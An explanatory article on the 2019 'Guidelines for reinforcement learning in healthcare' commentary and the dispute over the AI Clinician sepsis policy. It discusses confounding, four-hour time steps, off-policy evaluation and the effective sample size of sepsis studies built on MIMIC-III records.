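# "Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare" and the Critique of Clinical Reinforcement Learning

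## The two papers and the sepsis studies behind them

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* is a three-page commentary by Omer Gottesman, Fredrik Johansson and five colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published on 7 January 2019. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning that searches for the sequence of decisions with the best long-term result. The commentary is for people who have to judge medical studies in which an RL algorithm has used the records of past patients to work out how doctors ought to treat future ones. Gottesman and Johansson contributed equally as lead authors. Gottesman was at Harvard, as was Finale Doshi-Velez, the senior Harvard author. Johansson and David Sontag were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The other three were Matthieu Komorowski and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London and Leo Anthony Celi of MIT and Beth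 Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Those three had published a study of this kind a few months earlier.

Gottesman and colleagues give readers three questions to ask. The first is whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. If it did not, it can wrongly attribute the signs of severe illness to treatment. The second is, in their words, "How big was that big data, really?" A cohort of thousands may contain very few patients whose actual treatment resembled what the algorithm recommends. The third is whether the system will behave as its designers intended with new patients, since a badly chosen reward or a change in hospital practice could prevent this. They hoped that readers who asked these questions would help hospital records inform practice sooner and more safely.

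Most of the evidence behind the questions comes from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a longer preprint from May 2018 by Gottesman, Johansson and 17 others. The commentary's seven authors all co-wrote it. The group trained an RL algorithm on data from sepsis patients, ran the usual tests, and found that the tests could give good scores to treatment rules that no doctor would accept. The preprint includes equations, plots and a list of recommendations for researchers who build such systems. The commentary has no equations and is written for clinicians who read the finished studies.

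### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Both papers use sepsis as their example. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. The current definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and evidence of organ dysfunction. Sepsis caused an estimated 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021, according to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the leading cause of death in hospitals.

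Besides treating the infection, the intensive-care doctor has to keep the patient's blood pressure high enough to supply the organs. Intravenous fluids raise it by filling the circulation, while vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine (the usual first choice), narrow the blood vessels. The doctor adjusts both doses repeatedly over several days, and each choice affects the patient's condition at the next decision. Fluid that raises the pressure in the morning can build up in the tissues and injure organs later in the week. Practice varies widely between doctors, and clinicians face the choice of vasopressor hourly without a clear answer from trials.

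An RL algorithm for sepsis has to evaluate a dose by everything that may follow from it, including later doses, whereas a program that reads a scan makes only one prediction. The terms used to describe this problem recur throughout the dispute. The set-up in the 2018 preprint is a convenient place to learn them, because most later work on sepsis uses something close to it.

Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital from 2001 to 2012. For each patient they had 47 features (demographics, vital signs, laboratory results), which they summarised in four-hour steps, and they knew whether the patient had died within 90 days of admission to intensive care.

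The *state* summarizes the patient at one moment, and the *action* is the treatment chosen then. Gottesman and colleagues sorted fluid doses into five levels, one for no fluid and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors had actually given. They did the same with vasopressors, which made 25 possible combinations, or actions, at every step. The algorithm did not control antibiotics or any other treatment. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that specifies the action to take in each state.

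The *reward* is a number that scores the result. In this set-up it is zero at every step until the last, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. An algorithm could instead earn something at each step for, say, a good blood pressure, but a good blood pressure does not reliably go with survival. Adding up the rewards over a patient's whole history *H* gives the total

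$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t ,$$

and the *value* of a policy is the average total that patients would collect if doctors treated them by that policy:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{H \sim \pi}\left[R^{H}\right].$$

Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and applied a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward loses 5% of its value for every four-hour step before it arrives. In their cohort, 21% of patients died and the average stay lasted 13 steps. The doctors' treatment therefore had a value of roughly 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or about 30. A policy would score higher if it saved more lives, or if it saved the same number in shorter stays.

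RL uses states because there are too many possible courses of treatment to compare whole courses and see which did best. With 25 options per step, two steps allow 625 different courses, and 13 steps allow more than a billion billion, far more than any hospital has patients. RL instead assumes that the state contains everything that matters about the past. It treats two patients in the same state as interchangeable, whatever brought them there, so it can learn about the next step from every patient who was ever in that state. The gain is enormous, but it depends entirely on the state leaving out nothing important.

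In a computer game, the algorithm could try its policy thousands of times and improve it from the results. Doing the same with patients would mean giving sick people doses without evidence that they were better than current practice, and some patients might die as a result. The learned policies give little reason to take that risk. The algorithm in the preprint, for example, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Researchers therefore have to estimate the value of a new policy from the records of patients whom doctors treated under a different one, a task known as *off-policy evaluation*, and this is still the norm in the field. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) presents a new algorithm on the MIMIC-III sepsis cohort, again with 25 actions and no test on live patients.

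### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* online on 22 October 2018, with Omar Badawi and Anthony Gordon. The paper describes a policy for fluids and vasopressors called the AI Clinician. They built it from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions, using 48 variables in four-hour steps and up to 72 hours of data around the estimated onset of sepsis.

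They first grouped all the four-hour summaries into 750 clusters of similar measurements and treated each cluster as a state. More clusters would have distinguished patients more finely but left many states nearly empty. They added two states for death and discharge. For each state and each of the 25 actions, they then counted how often patients had moved to every other state, which gave them a table of transition probabilities *T*. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the algorithm could choose only among treatments that doctors had used with some regularity.

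That table works as a crude simulator of an intensive-care unit, and the best policy inside the simulator is a matter of calculation. Under a policy π the value of a state *s* is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s', s, \pi(s))\,\bigl[R(s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr],$$

where *s′* runs over the states the patient might enter next, *R* is the reward on entering them (+100 for survival, −100 for death, otherwise zero), and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. The computer starts from a random policy and works out the value of every state under it. It then changes the treatment in each state to the one with the highest expected total, recalculates, and repeats until no change brings an improvement.

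A different random sample of patients gives different clusters and hence a different policy. Komorowski and colleagues therefore built 500 candidate models, each from a random 80% of the MIMIC-III data, and scored each policy on the other 20%. They used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment fits the policy being tested. They also resampled the patients many times to see how much each score varied, then kept the candidate with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. This rule is cautious, but the top score among 500 candidates will still be partly due to luck, and fresh data are needed to measure how much.

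The fresh data covered 79,073 admissions to 128 US hospitals and came from a database belonging to Philips, the medical-device company. It did not include deaths at 90 days, so the study used deaths in hospital instead. For these patients, the median estimate of the value of the AI Clinician's policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under its recommendations. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations.

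Since 200 points separate a survivor from a death, a gap of 27.6 points corresponds to roughly 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where about 16 per 100 died in hospital. Taken literally, the gap means the policy would have prevented nearly all sepsis deaths in those hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim this. They wrote that the system would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials with real-time data, and testing in other healthcare settings. But they also wrote in their abstract that the value of its treatments was on average "reliably higher" than that of human clinicians.

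### The dispute

That claim drew an attack within months. On 8 February, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected to how the system represented patients, to its reward and above all to its scoring, under which a policy of giving no drugs at all usually beat the doctors. They warned that it could do great harm if hospitals used it. They also complained that they had asked for the code on 31 October 2018, were told it would appear on a website, and eventually rebuilt the method themselves on 5,366 patients, receiving a link to the original code only on 4 February. The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in March in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that a very large number of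 people had wanted the code, so they had set up a public site, which went online in January. This is compatible with the critics' account. They added that a different model on a smaller and sicker group of patients could not show whether their own results were reproducible. They called the AI Clinician a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use as a medical device, and cited the 2019 commentary as guidance they had helped to write on the safe use of such data.

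Komorowski, Faisal and Celi co-wrote both the AI Clinician paper and the commentary that teaches readers to distrust such studies. Komorowski and his colleagues also thanked Doshi-Velez and Gottesman for help with the methods of the AI Clinician study. In the 2018 preprint, Gottesman and his co-authors tested a model they had trained themselves, not the AI Clinician, though the two designs are closely related. The preprint appeared in May, five months before the AI Clinician paper, which *Nature Medicine* was still considering.

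| | Model in the 2018 preprint | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cohort | 19,275 MIMIC-III patients | 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions |
| Variables | 47 | 48 |
| Time step | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Patient states | 750 in the main evaluation | 750, plus death and discharge |
| Actions | 25 | 25 |
| Reward | +100 or −100, at the end only | +100 or −100, at the end only |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
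| Repetition | 50 random splits of the data | 500 candidate models |
| Test on other hospitals | none | 79,073 admissions |

The AI Clinician may therefore have any fault that the preprint traces to the parts of the design they share, such as the four-hour summaries, the clustering or the single reward at the end. Each fault would still need to be checked in the AI Clinician itself, because its final policy was chosen differently and tested on far more patients.

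## Confounding and the summary of the patient

A doctor who sets a vasopressor dose needs to know whether the patient has heart disease and what has happened over the past day. In the commentary, Gottesman and colleagues first ask whether the algorithm had the same information, because missing information can lead to confounding. A confounder is a factor that affects both the treatment a patient receives and the outcome, and severity of illness is the usual example. Severely ill sepsis patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse, so an analysis that ignores severity can make early fluids look harmful.

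To see how large the error can be, suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, and its doctors give a drug mainly to the severely ill patients.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both severity groups, yet 41% of the treated patients die, compared with 20% of the untreated. An algorithm whose state includes severity would compare patients of similar severity and treat everyone, and about 55 of the 200 would then die. An algorithm without severity could learn only from the bottom row. It would conclude that the drug doubles the risk of death and recommend never giving it. It would predict that this policy cuts deaths from 61 to 40, but deaths would actually rise to 70.

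The bottom row doesn't show the mistake. Another hospital, where doctors tossed a coin to decide who got a drug that really was harmful, could have produced the same four numbers, and no calculation on them could tell the two hospitals apart. This is why Gottesman and colleagues write in the preprint that statistics alone can never verify that the data include every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge that, and the possible confounders span the whole medical record, genetic make-up, and social and environmental circumstances. The researchers advise asking expert clinicians whether the state leaves out anything they would want to know.

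Intensive care data probably leave out some confounders. Doctors act on how a patient looks and on their overall impression, as the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and databases rarely record either. Emergency patients often arrive with no earlier record at the hospital. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the first antibiotics, and can also make death more likely.

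### Why sequences make it worse

When treatment involves a sequence of decisions, an analyst has to know what the doctor knew at every step, not just once. Earlier doses also change the patient's condition, which affects the next dose, and small errors can multiply. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) constructed a deliberately simple case in which a drug has no effect. A hidden coin toss determines whether the patient will recover. The doctors have a faint sense of the result, so at each step they are slightly more likely to treat the patients who will recover.

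The size of that tendency is a number Γ, the most by which the hidden factor can multiply the odds of treatment between two patients with identical records. With Γ = 1 there is no hidden influence. After *T* decisions, the share of good outcomes among patients who received the drug every time is

$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}} .$$

With Γ = 2, doctors treat future survivors 59% of the time and the others 41% of the time. After one decision, the drug seems to give a 59% chance of recovery, when the true chance is 50%. Over 13 decisions, the average stay in the preprint's cohort, the same slight tendency makes the chance of recovery appear to be 99% with constant treatment and 1% with none. More data would not correct this, because the formula already assumes infinitely many patients.

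The hidden influence is much stronger in the severity example, where the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severely ill patients and 1 to 4 for mildly ill ones. If nobody records severity, Γ is therefore 16.

### Information lost in the summary

Even when a hospital records a confounder, the algorithm can lack it because the designer left it out of the state. Gottesman and colleagues use vasopressors to show how hard it is to choose what to include. Predicting the response to the next dose might require the last dose, the total so far, or the time and size of every dose, depending on the clinical problem. If a designer puts the severe and mild patients of the example into one state, the algorithm is again limited to the bottom row of the table, even though severity is in the database.

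The preprint includes a test of how much such choices matter. The group sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters with k-means, a standard method that starts from randomly placed cluster centres and adjusts them until each patient belongs to the nearest one. They then learned a policy using the clusters as states. They repeated this four times, changing only the random starting points, and the new policies agreed with the first on 26 ± 5% of treatment choices. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original 100-cluster policy fell to 14 ± 2%.

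Two policies that picked uniformly at random among the 25 actions would agree 4% of the time, so the learned policies have something in common, but not much. The test does not identify a lost confounder, and some disagreements may be between neighbouring doses that make little difference to a patient. But a doctor who received one of these recommendations would have about a one-in-four chance of getting the same advice from an equally defensible run of the same program.

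The problem also affects methods that don't use clustering. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Mingyu Lu, Doshi-Velez and three colleagues varied the data preparation and modelling choices for one such method, based on neural networks, using data from sepsis patients. The method was sensitive to these choices in every case they examined.

### The four-hour step

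One of those choices is the length of the time step. Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician's four-hour steps because a septic patient's blood pressure can change greatly within four hours, and vasopressors act almost at once. Within a single step, the pressure can plummet, the doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The four-hour summary may then show a normal pressure together with a vasopressor dose. An algorithm could learn from many such summaries that patients with normal pressure should get vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues therefore used one-hour steps in their own reconstruction.

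This is confounding again, because the fall in pressure prompted the treatment and affected the patient's chances, but averaging removed it from the data. Before the AI Clinician appeared in print, Schulam (2018) made the general argument, in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, that cutting records into time bins creates a form of confounding.

Komorowski and colleagues conceded in their reply that four hours is "quite coarse". They described it as a first compromise between having enough data in each step and following sudden changes, and said later versions might use shorter steps. They also thought the critics were asking for the wrong tool, because a system that reacts quickly to low pressure would copy what doctors already try to do. They wanted to answer slower questions, such as how much fluid a patient needs and when to start vasopressors. This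 is a fair account of their aim, but it does not answer the objection, since a false link between normal pressure and vasopressors would distort the answers to those questions too.

The critics had also complained that nobody had shown how well the AI Clinician's table of transition probabilities fitted real patients. In response, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients, moving them from state to state according to the table under the doctors' policy, and counted the deaths. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data. The average simulated stay lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 in the real data.

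These figures offer limited reassurance because the simulation tested the model under the doctors' decisions, while the dispute is about a different policy. A table made by counting patients' moves between states will reproduce those patients' overall death rate almost automatically if the virtual patients start in the same states and get the same treatments, even when its states mix very different people. In the invented example, a model that merges severe and mild patients correctly predicts 30.5% mortality under the doctors' policy, but it predicts 20% under a policy of never treating, when the true figure is 35%.

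Almost every later study kept the four-hour step. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in a controlled experiment on the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays. They replaced clusters with a neural network that summarises the history up to each step. They also paired each state with the treatment given in the *following* window, so that a measurement taken after a dose could not be treated as a reason for it. Because policies with different step lengths make different numbers of decisions, they devised rules for converting doses between step lengths and scored every policy on all four versions of the data.

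Short steps did best overall, but only with one of two training methods, in which a fixed estimate of the doctors' habits limited the treatments the algorithm could choose. On hourly data, the score is roughly the percentage of patients who would survive, and the doctors scored 94.1. With this method, the two-hour policy scored 96.3 (uncertainty range 94.1 to 98.0) and the eight-hour policy 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4), so the ranges overlap. The other method trained the estimate of the doctors' habits alongside the policy, and the order reversed. The two-hour policy scored 93.8 and the eight-hour policy 96.4, although the eight-hour figure was based on the equivalent of only 16 patients.

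The study supports trying shorter steps but gives no strong reason to think that four-hour steps ruined the earlier results. It cannot settle the critics' point, because its scores come from the same kind of records and assume that the states contain every confounder. If the states leave any out, the scores are wrong at every step length. Cutting a stay into hours instead of four-hour blocks also quadruples the number of decisions, which leaves more room for hidden influences to multiply and makes it harder to find patients whose treatment matched a new policy throughout.

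### A balance check on the standard sepsis problem

Statisticians who study single treatments routinely test for some of these faults, but Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) noticed in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* that RL researchers almost never use the test. It starts with a model that predicts, from the recorded measurements, how likely each patient was to get the treatment they got. Each patient is then weighted by the inverse of that probability. In the invented example, a treated severe patient had an 80% chance of treatment and counts as 1.25 people, while a treated mild patient had a 20% chance and counts as 5. The 80 severe and 20 mild patients in the treated group therefore stand for 100 of each. The untreated group also comes to 100 of each, so the two groups are now comparable. If groups still differ after weighting, the prediction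 model is wrong or something is missing from it.

Spear and colleagues applied this to the sepsis problem in its usual form, with stays of up to 18 four-hour steps. They compared patients who had received different sequences of doses. By convention, the standardised difference between groups should be below 0.25, and the sepsis data did not meet that threshold. On test data, the weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps. When they ignored vasopressors and kept only the five levels of fluid, the improvement lasted four steps. With all 25 actions, shortening the stays made little difference, as two or three steps improved whether the limit was 2, 5, 8 or 13. With fluids alone and a limit of five steps, all five improved.

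Multiplying the weights causes the problem. A patient who had a 20% chance of the treatment given at each of ten steps would count as almost ten million people, and some of the calculations overflowed the computer's arithmetic. Spear and colleagues showed that two standard remedies, capping the weights and dividing them by their total, did not restore balance over the whole stay, although they seemed to. Over long sequences, both remedies give nearly the same comparison as no weighting at all, so the method no longer corrects anything and its results no longer show that it has failed.

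They concluded that either the sepsis studies carry a high risk of bias or the existing checks are too noisy to judge such long sequences. In both cases, they argued, the studies cannot be called statistically robust. Passing the test would not have ruled out confounding either, because an unrecorded factor can be unbalanced even when all the recorded measurements are balanced.

A third explanation for the imbalance at later steps is that earlier treatment may have caused some of it. Fluids and vasopressors change blood pressure and much else, so patients who received different doses on the first day should look different on the second, even if the records omit nothing. The derivation of the check treats later measurements as unaffected by earlier doses. The results are therefore better evidence about the limits of the check than about hidden confounders in the sepsis data.

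### Limits on what hidden factors could do

When nobody can prove that the records are complete, researchers can use sensitivity analysis to find how incomplete the records would have to be to overturn a result. They assume a maximum strength for the hidden factor, such as a value of Γ, and calculate the best and worst values the policy could have under that assumption. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a narrow range means the estimate can be trusted despite the confounding, and a wide one means researchers should collect better data first.

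If hidden factors can affect every decision, the range soon becomes too wide to use for long sequences. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assumed that hidden factors affect only one decision. In their example, doctors may base the first decision about antibiotics on unrecorded information, and the team then follows standard protocols. They tested the method in a sepsis simulator with at most five steps, where they set the hidden influence to Γ = 5. The method could show that giving antibiotics immediately was the better policy for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder calculation could no longer show this at 1.75.

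That is a real gain for problems of this kind, but the AI Clinician deals with a different kind, in which doctors repeatedly adjust fluids and vasopressors at the bedside and their impression of the patient can influence every adjustment. The method also had difficulty beyond about ten steps, because too few patients had followed the policy under test, and the AI Clinician's patients averaged more than 14 steps.

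Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, allowed a hidden factor at every step and applied their bounds to records of real sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Their measure of the factor's strength, Λ, limits how far it can shift the odds of a treatment from what the records alone would predict. They scored death as −1 and leaving hospital as +1. When they assumed no hidden factor, a policy learned in the ordinary way looked strongly beneficial for most patients. At Λ = 2, which they call modestly strong, the policy's average worst-case value was slightly below zero, so it could have done more harm than good.

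They also trained a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. Its average value stayed above zero at Λ = 2, but at Λ = 3 its values were mostly negative too. As Λ increased from 1 to 2.5, the number of patients it assigned both drugs rose more than tenfold, and it assigned no treatment to many more patients.

These worst cases show that the ordinary policy's apparent benefit depends on assuming that the database holds nearly everything doctors act on, which few intensive-care doctors would accept. They do not show that the policy would harm anyone. The true outcome could even be worse than the bounds, because the method requires that hidden factors not persist from one step to the next, and some do, such as an undiagnosed heart condition that lasts for the whole stay.

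The strength of the hidden factor cannot be estimated from the data, even with a larger database. The estimate has to come from elsewhere, for example from doctors who can say how much they rely on information they never record. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) demonstrates the problem with simulated sepsis patients whose doctors know who has diabetes, though the records omit it. The resulting uncertainty was greatest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects depended on diabetes, and adding patients did not reduce it.

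## Judging a policy from past records

Even records that contained every confounder might include too few patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues call the number of such patients the effective sample size, and it is the subject of the commentary's second question, about how big the big data really was. The number depends on the policy as well as the hospital, so the same database can have thousands of patients for judging one policy and a few dozen for judging another.

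### Weighting patients by agreement

When the two papers appeared, most methods of off-policy evaluation relied on importance sampling. It estimates a policy's value as a weighted average of what happened to real patients:

$$\hat V^{\pi_e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n , \qquad w_n = \prod_{t=0}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

*N* is the number of patients, *R*ₙ is the total reward of patient *n*, π_e is the new policy being evaluated and π_b is the doctors' policy. Each factor in the weight *w*ₙ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy would give some dose 60% of the time and doctors gave it 20% of the time, receiving that dose triples the patient's weight. With enough patients, the average approaches the true value of the new policy. Researchers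 have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, since no hospital records them.

Most learned policies are deterministic, which means they recommend one action in each state. The top of each fraction is then 1 if the patient received that action and 0 otherwise, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If doctors matched the policy for twelve steps but chose the next higher dose at the thirteenth, the patient's record has zero weight in the estimate.

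Suppose doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time at each step. Over 13 steps, they would agree at every step for 0.7¹³, or about 1%, of patients. In a group of 3,855 patients, that is about 37 people, and at 50% agreement it would be less than one.

### The test on 3,855 patients

The figure of 3,855 is the size of the test set in the preprint. Gottesman and colleagues split their sepsis patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and scoring it on the other 20%. They tried four refinements of importance sampling:

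- The per-decision version weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This gains little when the only reward comes at the end.
- The weighted per-decision version also divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. The estimates vary less but become biased.
- The doubly robust version starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted patients to correct it.
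- The weighted doubly robust version combines the last two ideas.

The two versions without the division gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The other two gave believable values, but the group warned that the first pair's impossible results should also reduce confidence in the second pair.

On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. They left or died after an average of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the whole cohort. The estimate for a policy meant to guide days of intensive care therefore came from a few patients with short stays. The group also tested a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to current practice as a deterministic policy can get. Even then, only 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 6 steps.

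The preprint's effective sample size is a count of patients with non-zero weights. Most later studies use a stricter formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2} .$$

If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the number of patients. If 24 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it gives 1.5, because that one patient almost determines the average. The formula can never give more than the number of patients with non-zero weights, so the preprint's 25 is an upper limit. The difference between the two figures matters when researchers soften a deterministic policy by giving every other action a small probability. If they spread 1% over the other 24 actions, every patient has a non-zero weight and the count rises to 3,855, but each disagreement over a dose that doctors chose 20% of the time still divides a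 patient's weight by nearly 500. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports a Kish figure of 93.6 for 44,894 stroke patients.

Another method calculates a policy's value inside the learned model of how patients move between states, without using weights. These estimates varied much less between splits, but they were too optimistic. The same approximation that values the doctors' treatment at about 30 would give a policy 50 only if no patients died, and 70 only if no patients died and stays lasted about seven steps instead of 13.

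The group then compared the learned policy with the doctors' treatment, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors under the weighted doubly robust method, but that method relies on a model whose estimates are too optimistic. Under the weighted per-decision method, which uses no model, the advantage disappeared, and never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy.

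### The zero-drug policy

Only patients who received neither drug can count towards the score of a zero-drug policy, and doctors leave patients untreated mainly when they are not very ill. Weighting is supposed to correct for this. In the earlier example of severe and mild patients, each of the 20 untreated severe patients counts as five, which correctly gives 35% mortality without treatment. But if doctors had treated all the severe patients, there would be no untreated severe patients to weight, and the estimate would fall to 10%, the death rate of the untreated mild patients.

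Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, point out that a policy would score misleadingly well even if it withheld treatment only from critically ill patients. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from these patients, so the patients most likely to die would get weights near zero, and most of the negative rewards would barely count toward the policy's score.

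The AI Clinician paper contained the same anomaly. It plotted the scores of a zero-drug policy alongside the AI Clinician's, and Jeter and colleagues noticed that the zero-drug policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the AI Clinician's score was inflated in the same way. When a patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it barely affects the AI Clinician's score if the system would have chosen a different treatment. They wrote that the AI Clinician "does not get graded on the tough cases" and that it could learn to raise its score by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients.

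Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients and said it could not be compared with the others. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. They wrote that its policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it is even less like zero treatment than the doctors' policy. They also argued that if a bias towards healthy untreated patients were prominent, the system would recommend no drugs most of the time, which it does not do.

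This does show that the AI Clinician is not in effect a zero-drug policy. It also exposes a mistake in the critics' account, since the system learned its policy from the table of transition probabilities, without using the score, and so could not have learned to exploit it. But this also undermines the reply, because the doses in a policy learned without the score cannot show whether the score is biased. The developers did use the score later to choose one model out of 500, and that choice would favour any model whose recommendations happened to differ from what doctors gave the patients who died.

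The comparison of average doses also leaves open the possibility that the AI Clinician's score came largely from patients who needed no vasopressor and received none, since it would give none about 70% of the time. To rule this out, the developers would have had to report how many patients accounted for most of the weight in the estimate, how ill they were and how long they stayed. The reply gives none of these figures. It says there is "no indication" that the method favours the least sick patients, and it acknowledges that the estimates and their confidence intervals may be biased.

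Jeter and colleagues also described a patient for whom their reconstruction of the system recommended no treatment over many hours, although the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of that time. The developers objected that this was a single cherry-picked patient and that the reconstruction was a different model from theirs. They also found the case odd, because the patient's own doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They were right that one case from another model proves little about theirs. Still, reading individual recommendations is a sensible check when the statistics are this weak, and Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinicians do it.

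### U-shaped plots

Some researchers draw a plot instead of doing these calculations. For each patient, they subtract the recommended dose from the dose the doctor gave, then plot mortality against the difference. If the policy is good, mortality should be lowest where the difference is zero and rise on both sides, forming a U. The preprint's learned policy produced a clear U for both fluids and vasopressors.

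Gottesman and colleagues then drew the same plots for random treatment and for no treatment, and got similar curves. For vasopressors, they could not distinguish the three policies. With the no-treatment policy, the difference is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other policies produce similar plots because researchers group doses into levels. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every level except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, its plot nearly matches the no-treatment plot.

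The AI Clinician paper used such a plot to support its claim that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommendations. Jeter and colleagues objected that patients who got more fluid than recommended may have been sicker to begin with. They also noticed that in MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than recommended, but in the Philips database a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres made no difference to mortality. The developers replied that the MIMIC-III test set was much smaller and therefore noisier, and that trials had not settled whether restricting fluids does harm.

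They also disclosed a more basic flaw. The plot used each patient's average difference, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They redrew it using the sum of the absolute differences and said that this "gives a different picture". The new version stops opposite errors from cancelling, but it still doesn't account for how sick each patient was. It may make that problem worse, because the sum grows with every step and every large dose, and the sickest patients tend to have more of both.

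### Staying close to practice

The preprint advises researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have used often enough to evaluate, and to prefer policies that resemble what doctors do. Its authors hope an algorithm can identify the best of the decisions doctors made and help others copy them, but they do not expect it to discover an excellent treatment that no doctor ever tried. They also suggest policies that offer several options, with a level of confidence for each. The doctor would choose among them, and more patients in the records would have received a treatment the policy allowed.

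Komorowski and colleagues said they had followed the first part of this advice by excluding rare treatments. In their reply, they reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where they chose it 5% of the time or less. Even 5% is low, since at that rate only one patient in 400 would receive the recommended action twice in a row. Excluding rare treatments makes the algorithm less likely to recommend an almost untested action at a single step, but it does not ensure that the records include patients whose treatment followed the whole policy.

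The developers also wanted the system to do more than make small adjustments. The January commentary, which three of them co-wrote, says RL from hospital records will be most reliable "for refining existing practices rather than discovering new treatment approaches". Their March reply, however, says algorithms may point towards treatment patterns that are "new or infrequent", and defends giving low-dose vasopressors to many patients who had received none. This may be medically sound, and the reply cites a trial in which earlier vasopressors improved the control of shock. But the further a policy moves from existing practice, the harder it is to judge from past records.

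### Later tests of the scoring methods

Five years after the dispute, Luo, Pan and colleagues ran 17,550 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data for *Position* (2024). They scored ten policies on nine measures, using three reward designs and 13 groups of patients, with five random seeds. The policies included deliberately naive ones, such as random doses or the maximum dose for everyone. They argued that if one of these naive policies scores better than the doctors, researchers should distrust the scoring method.

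Some estimates rated random or maximum doses above the doctors' own treatment. One reward design subtracted points at every step according to how ill the patient was, so all the totals were negative, and the doctors scored −4.39. Weighted importance sampling scored random doses at −3.84, better than the doctors, and maximum doses at −4.62, slightly worse. The doubly robust method scored the same maximum-dose policy at −0.19, which would make it far better than the doctors.

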